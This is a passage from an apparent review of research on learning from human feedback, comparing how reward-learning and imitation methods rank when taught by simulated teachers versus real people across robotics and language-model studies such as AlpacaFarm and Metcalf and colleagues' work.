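Only the last row uses people's own ratings, which came from 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. A correlation of 0.40 is a clear improvement but leaves a lot of disagreement. The first row relies on Gemini both to label the real users' reactions and to classify whether the simulated users were being critical. Gemini also got the highest score on this measure, 79, when told to act like a user, which may partly reflect agreement with its own labels.

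Naous and colleagues used the simulated users' ratings as rewards to train a small assistant. Gemini also graded the final test, checking the assistant's answers against lists of requirements. The share of requirements met rose from 28.8 to 41.4 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent when the simulated user was an untrained model that gave its own ratings. Using lists makes the test more objective than a general rating, but Gemini both shaped the teacher's standards and graded the assistant, which is a milder form of the circularity in simulated preferences.

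Measures of how closely simulated users resemble real ones also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. They then checked whether four existing sets of measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Two sets detected six faults each, one detected five and one detected none. Their own set detected all ten, though they designed it with these faults in mind.

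Measures of how closely simulated users resemble real people can mislead. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people did. When the researchers forced them to stop early, their conversations became more realistic in length and some likeness scores rose, even though the simulated users had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections.

Favouritism is the most worrying fault for a comparison because it changes which agent wins, and all four earlier sets of measures missed it. Zhou and colleagues then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on tasks such as web apps and games. They checked whether each simulator ranked the agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, whether its simulated users behaved like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user kept to the goals and manner of the person it represented.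 No simulator came first on all three, and the one that ranked the agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like people.

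## Do rankings found with simulated teachers hold with people?

A researcher who has compared two methods using simulated teachers may hope that, with human teachers, agents will reach about the same scores or that the same method will still be better. Choosing between methods depends only on their order, but most of the evidence is about scores, and either can hold without the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A scores 80 and method B scores 76 with a simulated teacher. If people then get 60 from A and 55 from B, the simulation was far too optimistic about both but picked the right winner. If people get 76 from A and 79 from B, the simulation was within 4 points each time and picked the wrong winner. Let c_A and c_B be the changes in the two scores when people replace the simulated teacher. A stays ahead if

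simulated score of A − simulated score of B > c_B − c_A.

A large lead in simulation is therefore more likely to hold with people than a small one, and a change that affects both methods equally doesn't alter their ranking. Checking the ranking requires human results for at least two methods, so even a careful study of one method can't confirm it.

### One algorithm and a crowd of teachers

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of scores. The researchers used preferences to teach a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Some agents learned from human labels, each the majority answer of 50 people who judged the same pair of clips. Others learned from a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. Each agent received 1,000 labels in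 ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000, and then practised without further feedback until step 500,000. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds.

They divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round: people | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round: simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
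| After the last round: people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round: simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The scores were almost the same during teaching but diverged afterwards, when each agent practised against a fixed reward function. An agent's score then depended on how accurately that function rated behaviour that no teacher had seen. Metcalf and colleagues think that people could not guide the agent as precisely as the program once its behaviour came close to the target, so the reward functions learned from people were less accurate for very good behaviour.

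People's answers fit this explanation only partly. If the late comparisons had been harder to judge, people should have disagreed more, but they agreed more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. By the later rounds, people agreed with each other most about standing, the task on which they matched the simulated teacher least. They may have shared an idea of good standing that differs from the one in the reward function.

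Early in training, agents learned better from people than from simulated teachers. The first round gives the cleanest comparison because both kinds of teacher judged the same clips. After 20,000 more steps of practice, agents scored 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with simulated ones on standing, 0.87 and 0.69 on walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 on running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the gap to ties, because people often called two clips equally good and the simulated teacher never did. When a robot flails in both clips, a perfect simulated teacher still picks the one that earned slightly more reward, and the algorithm treats that choice as a real preference. In *B-Pref*, too, a simulated teacher that called close pairs a tie did better than the perfect one on one walking task.

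The share of pairs on which people and the program gave the same answer poorly predicted how similar their agents would be. In the first round, their labels matched for 75 per cent of pairs on walking and only 58 per cent on running, but the agents' scores were much closer on running. Keeping only the pairs that people agreed about most didn't help much either. Agents that learned from the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored lower than agents that learned from 100 random pairs on both standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87). They scored higher on running (1.08 against 1.01), but that difference could be chance.

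A crowd is also a better teacher than most users will have. The 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements, which would take about 370 hours at the rate assumed in the Atari study. If each person picks the better clip 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 50 people picks it about 90 per cent of the time. A single person teaching a robot at home would make many more mistakes than the crowd.

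Metcalf and colleagues conclude that findings from simulated teachers are likely to carry over to people until the final round of feedback. That is reasonable for the scores of the one algorithm they tested, but without a second algorithm they could not test whether rankings carry over. On the standing task, replacing the simulated teacher with people lowered their algorithm's score by 0.35 late in training. A second algorithm that scored 0.2 lower with the simulated teacher, but lost only 0.1 with people, would have overtaken it.

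### When the score measures something else

The comparison by Christiano and colleagues also covers a single algorithm. On simulated robot tasks, they collected 700 preferences from people and compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated preferences. People's preferences ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. In Atari games, agents that learned from 5,500 human preferences often did about as well as agents that learned from 40 per cent fewer simulated ones.

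These are rough estimates. Each human result comes from one run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short. The researchers also removed a penalty for large forces at the robots' joints from the ground-truth reward, since people can't see them in a video. This made the scores easier to match.

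On one robot task, Ant, people's preferences produced a much better agent than simulated preferences did. The contractors who compared the clips were told to choose the robot that was standing upright, and to choose the one moving faster to the right only if both or neither were upright. The reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but added it to the other rewards, so a fast enough robot could score higher without standing. In an invented example, the robot in clip A stands and earns 1 for speed and 1 for being upright, while the robot in clip B has toppled over but slides along quickly and earns 3 for speed. The simulated teacher prefers B because its total reward is higher, but a person who follows the instructions prefers A.

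The two teachers were therefore using different criteria, and the score measured only the simulated teacher's. People did well on that score because a robot that can stand is in a good position to learn to run. Christiano and colleagues describe the instruction as useful reward shaping. A gap between human and simulated feedback can come from the teachers' skill or from their instructions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

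Another example is the robot that a crowd taught to walk in Metcalf and colleagues' study. It scored 0.80 late in training, but both its feet sometimes left the ground, which means it was running. The score therefore overstates how satisfied someone who wanted a walking robot would have been.

The effect of using people also varied between games. In Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and their agent outscored one trained by the same learning algorithm on the game's own reward. In Q\*bert, the agent taught by people never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. If c can be positive in one game and negative in another for the same method, it could easily differ between methods too. Christiano and colleagues compared several versions of their algorithm, for example with one reward model instead of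 three, but only with simulated teachers, so their experiments don't show whether people would rank those versions the same way.

### Two methods at a time

Two small studies tested a pair of methods with both simulated and human teachers. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* compared preference algorithms with and without a pre-training step called SDP. Software labels 50,000 steps of random behaviour with the lowest possible reward, and the reward function learns from these labels before the teacher gives any preferences. In 36 tests of four algorithms with simulated teachers, SDP significantly improved performance in 23 and never made it significantly worse. On a version of Cart Pole in which the agent must first swing the pole up, SDP raised the average final return of the algorithm PEBBLE from 226 to 534.

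Sixteen people then taught agents using PEBBLE with and without SDP. Twelve taught the Cart Pole task, giving 48 preferences per agent, and seven taught a pendulum to swing up, giving 40 per agent; three people did both. PEBBLE did better with SDP than without it on both tasks, so the ranking on Cart Pole was the same as with simulated teachers.

Each person taught one agent with SDP and one without. The researchers call this a between-subjects design, but that term normally means that each person uses only one method. They don't report which method came first, so practice may have favoured one of them.

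Two methods can keep their order by luck, since even an irrelevant simulation would give the right order half the time. These two methods are also closely related. SDP mainly teaches the agent that random behavior is bad, which is true whoever gives the preferences. A bigger test would rank all four algorithms with people. In simulation on Cart Pole, the MRN algorithm came third of the four without SDP and first with it, but the human teachers used only PEBBLE.

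*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares two algorithms that learn a reward function from rated clips. The older, RbRL, assigns a range of returns to each rating and pushes the predicted return of every clip with that rating towards the middle of the range. The newer, R4, takes one clip with each rating, ranks these clips by predicted return, and adjusts the reward function until the ranking agrees with the ratings. When both learned from recorded clips with simulated ratings, R4 did better on all three tasks.

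Eight people then rated recorded clips. Seven rated Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, and six rated Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. Both algorithms learned from the same 100 ratings per person, so differences in practice or effort could not favour either of them. These are the average final returns, where higher is better:

| | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
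| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Reacher is the only task that the researchers tested with both simulated and human ratings in this way, and R4 won both times. The human ratings were very different from the simulated ones, which makes the result more convincing. The simulated data had an equal number of clips at each rating and a fixed standard. People chose their own scales of 4 to 12 levels, and some used a particular rating for only one clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Even so, agents that learned from people's ratings did only slightly worse on Reacher than those that learned from simulated ones. Seven of the eight people had expertise in computing, so other users might give ratings that are harder to learn from.

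### Longer rankings

A ranking of six methods is much less likely to match by luck. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared six methods on two robot tasks, Lift and Can. Four people supervised the robots as they learned with each method, and stepped in when they thought a robot needed help. The researchers then replaced the people with three programs. One stepped in based on the robot's progress, another based on how far the robot's actions fell short of good ones, and the third at random, about as often as people had.

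The six methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based program as with people. Two unrelated rankings of six methods would match exactly only once in 720 times. But four people on two tasks are little evidence that the program would work elsewhere, and the researchers designed it themselves. People may also step in for other reasons on a task where progress is harder to see.

The largest direct test of whether methods rank in the same order with simulated teachers as with people concerns language models, which learn from preferences between written answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of training a model to follow instructions. In the simulated condition, language models gave the preferences and judged the finished systems. In the human condition, paid crowdworkers did both. Each system's score was the percentage of instructions for which judges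 preferred its answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

These are the results for the six systems that the researchers trained and tested in both conditions:

| | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 example answers, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 example answers, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
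| Copying preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The top three methods use a reward function learned from the preferences. PPO trains the model to increase this reward, while the second method generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Expert iteration trains the model on answers selected in a similar way. All the methods that use preferences start from the model trained on 10,000 examples.

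Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 between the two conditions over eleven systems. Several of the eleven were existing models of very different quality, from 6.5 per cent for one with no instruction training to 69.8 per cent for GPT-4 with human judges. Almost any sensible judge would put those two in the right order. Without the existing models, the correlation was 0.94. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

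correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

The sum of d² is 2 because the two models trained only on example answers, which were neighbours in the ranking, swapped places. The four methods that use preferences kept their order. In simulation, the model trained on 52,000 examples led the other by 2.5 points. With people, its score was 1.5 points higher and the other's was 7.6 points higher, so it trailed by 3.6 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the swap may be due to chance.

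However, two more methods did so badly in simulation that the researchers never tested them with people. This saves money, but if the simulation had underrated a good method, nobody would have found out.

The simulation matched people's ranking of the methods much better than it matched their scores. When people were the judges, the PPO model trained on simulated preferences won 43 per cent of comparisons, the one trained on human preferences won 55 per cent, and the model both started from won 44 per cent. The simulation would therefore have helped someone choose a good method, but not train a better finished model.

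The simulation had to imitate people's inconsistency to rank the methods correctly. Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated judges, with different models and instructions, and reversed a quarter of the judges' preferences during training. They also tried a single GPT-4 judge with no added errors. It agreed with the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 per cent), but its judgements varied much less than people's. With this judge, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result.

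The likely reason is that inconsistent preferences produce a flawed reward function. An algorithm that searches very hard for a high predicted reward will eventually find answers that exploit the flaws, which people will like less. A very consistent teacher leaves fewer flaws to exploit, so it makes such a search look safer than it would be with people. Although the single GPT-4 judge was worse than the inconsistent group for ranking methods, it trained a better model with PPO. That model won 50 per cent of comparisons judged by people, compared with 43 per cent for PPO trained on the inconsistent group.

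Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and synthetic preferences are now common. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that such preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, although leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Similar scores do not establish that training methods would rank in the same order with both kinds of preferences.

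### Demonstrations from people and from programs

Evidence about demonstrations is less reassuring, although it concerns which algorithms learn best from them, not whether to use demonstrations or another kind of feedback. Many studies use demonstrations recorded from trained agents instead of people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether this affects which design works best. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of adversarial imitation, in which a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand, they had demonstrations from both people and trained agents.

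The best way to turn D into a reward changed with the demonstrator. With demonstrations from agents, ln D − ln(1 − D) worked best. With demonstrations from people, −ln(1 − D) did. The two rewards differ most for steps that look nothing like the demonstrations:

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |

An unfamiliar step earns almost nothing under the first reward but brings a heavy penalty under the second. The learning agent could not avoid unfamiliar steps on these tasks, because people ended each demonstration when they thought the task was complete, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the first, milder reward suited human demonstrations because the agent could not match them exactly.

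Showing the classifier the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with demonstrations from agents but hurt with those from people. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller classifiers and stronger measures against overfitting. One possible reason is that people pause to think. If a person waits a second before reaching for the door, the recording contains many steps of doing nothing and only a few of the movement that matters.

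Orsini and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from agents are not a good proxy for human ones, but say that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Part of the difference may come from the recording procedure, which let people stop early. If people had demonstrated for exactly 200 steps, the same reward might have worked best for both kinds of demonstration. The scores also have a problem like the one on Ant. The door task's reward is highest when the door is fully open, and people may have stopped slightly before that.

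The JumpStart study covers many more datasets. Omi and colleagues divided their 57 continuous-control datasets into five groups according to who or what had produced the recordings, and ranked ten algorithms in each group. A different algorithm often came first:

| Source of the recordings | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | ACT |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
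| Scripts | 8 | BCQ |
| Agents trained by behavioural cloning, at least in part | 4 | Decision Transformer |
| Reinforcement learning and a planner | 6 | ACT |

Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement between rankings used earlier for tuning, averaged 0.17 over all pairs of groups for the interquartile mean and 0.16 for the optimality gap. Without ties, the share of algorithm pairs that two groups put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.17 means they agree on about 58 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

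Much of this disagreement arises because small groups of datasets give unstable rankings, whichever kind of demonstrator they come from. When Omi and colleagues formed groups of the same sizes at random, τ averaged only about 0.26, which means that about 63 per cent of pairs were in the same order. The kind of demonstrator seems to add only about 5 percentage points of disagreement, and some of that may come from differences between the groups' tasks. Orsini and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same tasks for both kinds of demonstrator, though they had only two tasks.

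Rankings from different kinds of simulated demonstrators (scripts, trained agents and planners) also often disagreed with each other. They are therefore not interchangeable substitutes for people, and two laboratories that build their simulated demonstrators differently may recommend different algorithms.

### How often researchers check

Many researchers never find out whether their rankings hold with people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* includes a survey of 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024, covering conference, journal and workshop papers with experiments but excluding work on large language models. Of the 45 studies, 22 tested their methods with people other than the researchers, and the rest did not. The exact share is slightly uncertain because one paper appears in both groups. Of the studies that involved other people, 41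 per cent included non-experts. Among the 18 that reported the number of participants, the median was 19.

Researchers have checked rankings with people even less often than these figures suggest. Metcalf and colleagues point out that earlier studies with human feedback usually tested only the newly proposed method with people, and the older methods with simulated teachers. Such a study can show that people can teach with the new method, but not that it would still beat the older methods if people taught with those too.

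## What have studies found when people taught by more than one method?

In some studies, people taught with every method being compared. The results don't depend on how well a program imitates a teacher, but time, controls, practice and algorithms can still differ between conditions. In the 2011 pilot study, for example, demonstration's lead over evaluative feedback depended on which method people used first. Most of the studies below had more participants, and a few included extra tests to find the cause of a difference.

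### Demonstrations with and without preferences

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot to reach towards a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Each person used two systems, in an order the researchers balanced across participants. One system inferred a reward function from five demonstrations. The other, DemPref, used one demonstration and then 15 questions about which of two movements the person preferred. People gave demonstrations by steering the gripper with a keyboard. They later watched the robot perform the task in a new layout, three times with each reward function.

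Most people thought the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both questions). They didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although with 15 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. Many struggled with the keyboard, and with DemPref they also had to wait about 45 seconds for each question, or roughly 11 minutes of the session. Several complained about the wait.

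Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated agent would get about equally close to the true reward function with either system. In effect, they treated four demonstrations as worth 15 answers. This probably overstates the value of people's demonstrations, because the simulated ones came from a program that calculated good movements directly, without using a keyboard. Suppose a person's keyboard demonstration is worth half as much as the program's, and that the values add up. The first system's five demonstrations are then worth 2.5 of the program's, while DemPref's one demonstration and 15 answers are worth 4.5 (0.5 plus 4). Amounts of feedback that were equally useful in simulation would differ in value by almost a factor of two with people.

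DemPref's advantage may therefore come largely from the keyboard. Another possible cause is that people gave all their demonstrations in a single layout. The system that used only demonstrations often learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, and when a test layout put the block closer to the robot, the robot sometimes made no attempt to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied layouts would have helped.

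Even the result on ease of use may be specific to the questions DemPref asked. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment and a test of two rules for choosing questions. The original DemPref used volume removal, which chooses questions whose answers would rule out as many reward functions as possible. This can produce pairs of options that people can barely tell apart, such as a car merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The newer rule, information gain, also accounts for how sure the person is likely to be of the answer.

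Fifteen people tried both rules for choosing questions on two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them on the Fetch robot. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. If the first experiment had used these questions, people might have found DemPref easier than demonstrating.

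Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, added corrections, in which a person pushes or pulls the robot's arm during part of its movement. Fifteen people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. Everyone used four algorithms, in an order that varied between people, and gave each algorithm six pieces of feedback:

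| Algorithm | Demonstrations | Corrections | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The new algorithm | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two algorithms could also accept corrections, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that people preferred to keep giving full demonstrations.

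The new algorithm came closest to the ideal movement on all three tasks, though its lead over behavioural cloning was significant on only one. People rated it the best learner but no easier to teach. Mehta and Losey note that time may have influenced these opinions. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes with the new algorithm or behavioural cloning, and more than 15 with the other two methods. The survey results fit this explanation, since people significantly preferred the new algorithm to the two slower methods but not to behavioural cloning.

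The algorithm can explain why the robot moved better, though waiting time can't. Six pieces of feedback are very little data, and the new algorithm was designed to learn more from each one by comparing it with slightly altered copies. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the algorithm, Mehta and Losey also ran the new algorithm on different mixtures of feedback from simulated teachers. It did best with all three kinds, and better with corrections alone than with demonstrations alone, which they attribute to the robot updating its behaviour between corrections. With only demonstrations, it did worse than behavioural cloning. The evidence for mixing kinds of feedback therefore comes mainly from simulated teachers, because both the mixture and the algorithm changed in the experiment with people.

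### Showing the task or correcting the robot

In a pilot study reported in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people used two methods to teach a robot to separate one object from a group on a table. For whole demonstrations, they steered the robot through the entire task. For the DAgger algorithm, they watched the robot's own attempts and then gave the right command for each point along the way. With 60 trajectories, robots taught by whole demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those taught by DAgger 40 per cent.

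There are two likely reasons why DAgger did worse. People had to imagine what each command would have done without seeing its effect, and their commands were often inconsistent. A poorly trained robot also gets into awkward positions that need complicated recoveries, which may have made the lessons harder to learn. The pilot study can't separate these explanations because everyone who gave commands afterwards was also dealing with the robot's mistakes.

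Simulations provide limited evidence about the cause of the gap on the real robot. On 100 random grid worlds with a perfect teacher, DAgger did better than whole demonstrations when the agent used a simple linear model. When the agent used deep decision trees, which can represent much more complicated policies, both methods reached the teacher's level at the same rate. They still performed about equally when the teacher's labels were random 30 per cent of the time. This makes human error a more likely cause of the gap, but recovering from a mistake in a grid world may be much easier than untangling a pile of objects, and people's errors may be less random than the simulated ones.

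The simulations also show that the result of the comparison can depend on the learning model. DAgger did better with the linear model, but neither method had a clear advantage with decision trees, so a laboratory that tested only one of these models would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other.

### Three algorithms and ten minutes each

Suay (2016) gives a detailed account of an experiment first published in 2012, in which 31 people taught a small humanoid robot to clear toy bugs off a table. The battery-powered bugs wandered about, and the robot could pick one up, sweep one towards its pick-up spot, or wait. Everyone spent ten minutes with each of three algorithms:

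- In interactive reinforcement learning, people rewarded or punished the last action and could narrow the choice for the next one.
- In behaviour networks, they moved the robot's arms through the task.
- In confidence-based autonomy, the robot asked which action to take when it was unsure, and people could correct its last choice.

People taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with confidence-based autonomy, followed by interactive reinforcement learning. Nobody managed to teach sweeping with behaviour networks. Behaviour networks did best on waiting, but only because a robot that had learned no other action waited by default. Waiting was the right choice in 77.1 per cent of possible situations, so a robot that only waited could get a high overall score.

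Giving each method ten minutes suited some algorithms better than others. Interactive reinforcement learning divided the robot's view into 100 squares and had to learn the right action for each separately. A pick-up took about 9 seconds and a sweep about 5. If actions averaged 5 seconds, ten minutes would allow 120 of them, or just over one per square. No participant's robot learned the right action for more than about 22 per cent of the squares. Confidence-based autonomy could apply each example to nearby positions, so it needed far fewer examples. Its lead may therefore have come from how it generalised rather than from the kind of feedback people gave.

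Behaviour networks had a different problem. The robot built its plan from the order of events, so a bug that wandered past at the wrong moment became part of the plan. The robot had no display to show people this had happened. An expert who switched the bugs off and placed them by hand could teach the task with two demonstrations. Ordinary users might have done much better with a display or more practice.

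The order of the algorithms was only partly balanced. Suay used three rotating orders, so 20 of the 31 people used confidence-based autonomy immediately after behaviour networks, and nobody used it immediately after interactive reinforcement learning. Any benefit from practising with behaviour networks would mostly have helped confidence-based autonomy, the algorithm that won.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with users' opinions. Suay asked people how well the robot had learned, and the correlation between their answers and its accuracy was 0.39 for confidence-based autonomy, 0.16 for interactive reinforcement learning and −0.35 for behaviour networks. The negative correlation probably arose because people judged the robot by how many bugs it picked up, while the accuracy score mostly counted waiting. Palan and colleagues relied on users' opinions to judge which robot performed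 better, so their result depends on what those users noticed.

### Two buttons or a ten-point scale

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, compared two forms of evaluative feedback. They recruited 90 people online and showed them all the same 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The two groups took almost the same time on average, 29 minutes 22 seconds for good or bad and 29 minutes 56 seconds for scores.

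The second 100 clips repeated the first 100 so the researchers could measure consistency. People who rated clips as good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of clips. People who gave scores repeated the exact score for 25.2 per cent of clips, came within one point for 58.2 per cent, and came within two points for 77.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in consistency disappears if small mismatches are allowed.

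How much mismatch to allow is a matter of judgement, though. If people chose at random, their repeated answers would match half the time with two buttons, while with 11 possible scores they would match exactly 9 per cent of the time and fall within two points 40 per cent of the time. Relative to chance, people giving scores were no less consistent than the others when a two-point difference was allowed, but their answers would still cause problems for a learning algorithm that treats a 5 and a 7 as very different.

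The researchers then used each person's feedback to train a separate TAMER agent. Agents trained on unfiltered scores earned about 0.9 points less return than agents trained on good-or-bad answers, on a task where the maximum was 14. The researchers then applied STEADY, a filter that sorts each person's scores into a high and a low group and gives more weight to the clearer ones. Agents trained on the filtered scores earned 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad answers.

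This is a fair test of scores plus a filter against unfiltered good-or-bad answers. It doesn't show that scores are the better kind of feedback, because the good-or-bad answers had no filter for careless or inconsistent people. The researchers also developed STEADY on the same data they tested it on, so the filter may work better for these 45 people than for others.

### Ratings against preferences

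Two studies compared ratings with preferences and reached different conclusions. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RbRL, the older of the two rating algorithms compared in the previous section. Its twenty participants taught a simulated robot both by rating single clips as good or bad and by choosing between pairs of clips. They had 30 minutes with each method, in random order, with a 10-minute break between them. Seven taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught another robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

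People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. Much of the difference must come from watching two clips for each preference. Agents taught by ratings did at least as well as those taught by preferences, and people found ratings less demanding. The researchers used the hyperparameters from Christiano and colleagues' preference method for both algorithms, so tuning is unlikely to have favoured ratings.

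Ratings lead most clearly when White and colleagues look only at the best three people on each task. They did this because some participants seemed not to have understood the running task, and one person's ratings produced an agent with a negative final score. But choosing people by their results can exaggerate a difference or create one, especially if the best three are not the same for both methods. It would have been safer to set a rule before the experiment for excluding people who misunderstood the task. For the backflip, the researchers themselves compared videos of the best agents and thought the one taught by ratings looked better. This is weak evidence because they had invented the rating method.

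In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues found that preferences worked better than ratings. Thirty people taught a real humanoid robot, Pepper, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one method, so nobody could carry over a strategy from the other. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other chose the better of two attempts. The robot started from the same failed demonstration each time and stopped after five hits in a row or 80 attempts. The researchers set both algorithms to reduce their exploration at the same rate per attempt.

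Each kind of feedback had its own learning algorithm, so Hindemith and colleagues repeated the experiment with cameras in place of people. The cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup, and each algorithm learned from those distances in 30 runs.

| | Preferences | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| First hit, taught by people | Attempt 18.9 | Attempt 36.0 |
| First hit, taught by cameras | Attempt 27.9 | Attempt 24.1 |
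| Share of hits, taught by people | 30% | 18% |
| Share of hits, taught by cameras | 19% | 25% |

Preferences led by 12 percentage points in the share of hits when people gave the feedback, but stars led by 6 when cameras did. The difference in first hits was significant only with people. Better learning from accurate feedback therefore doesn't explain why the preference algorithm won with people. Without the camera comparison, the algorithm would have been an obvious explanation for the result, but few studies of human teaching include such a check.

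Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at giving preferences than star ratings. One reason, based on the interviews, is that many people in the star group gave near misses high ratings at first, then reserved those ratings for hits once the robot had succeeded. The same movement could get five stars early in the session and three later. People comparing two attempts did not have to keep a rating scale consistent.

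However, the cameras gave the star algorithm exact distances, which contain much more information than the five grades people could give. Some of the loss with people may come from having only five grades rather than from poor judgement. Rounding the cameras' distances to five grades and running the algorithm again would test this. The instructions may have mattered too, because nobody told participants that the star algorithm updated the robot only after every ten attempts. One person graded strictly to make the robot change its movement and was disappointed when it didn't.

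The two studies also measured effort differently. White and colleagues gave participants a fixed number of minutes to judge short clips, which favored the type of answer that was quicker to give. The Pepper study limited the number of attempts instead, because the robot had to perform each one in front of the teacher. Eighty attempts allowed 80 star ratings but only 40 preferences, and preferences still did better. They didn't save time, though. Sessions averaged 432 seconds with preferences and 389 with stars, a difference that could be due to chance.

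Ratings may therefore be the better choice when clips are plentiful and people's time is limited, while preferences may be better when each attempt wears out a robot. The unit of effort could explain why the studies disagree, but they also used different algorithms, tasks and rating scales.

### Judging actions or recommending them

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, twenty students taught an agent to drive the car in Mountain Car after a five-minute introduction that explained the best solution. Ten judged the agent's last action as right or wrong, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten told it whether to go left or right next, and it did. All the students had half a second at each step to press a key, and could change that interval. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or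 when they got tired.

Students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as students who judged actions. They also gave advice at almost twice as large a share of their opportunities, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. The study presents this as evidence that people are willing to help for longer when they can recommend actions. But it counted steps with advice rather than measuring how long people were willing to help, and someone might stop early because the agent already seemed to be doing well. Both groups reported being similarly content with how long they had spent.

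Slow key presses could explain much of the difference in accuracy, as the researchers suggest. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for several steps, so advice to go right is probably still good if it arrives one step late. But if a student presses "wrong" one step late, the agent may already have switched to a different action, and the algorithm punishes that one instead. TAMER avoids some of this by spreading credit over recent steps, but this agent had no such correction. With one, the students who judged actions might have looked much more accurate for the same key presses.

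The researchers also used a lenient threshold for significance, counting any p-value up to 0.1146 because the study was small. That number is exactly the p-value for one of their results, on how well students thought the agent followed their advice. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in number of steps and accuracy remain significant, but the difference in the share of opportunities used (p = 0.1097) doesn't.

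The experiment measured how people taught and was not designed to compare the finished agents. More accurate advice should help an agent learn, but how much it helps depends on the algorithm that uses it.

### When entrants choose their own method

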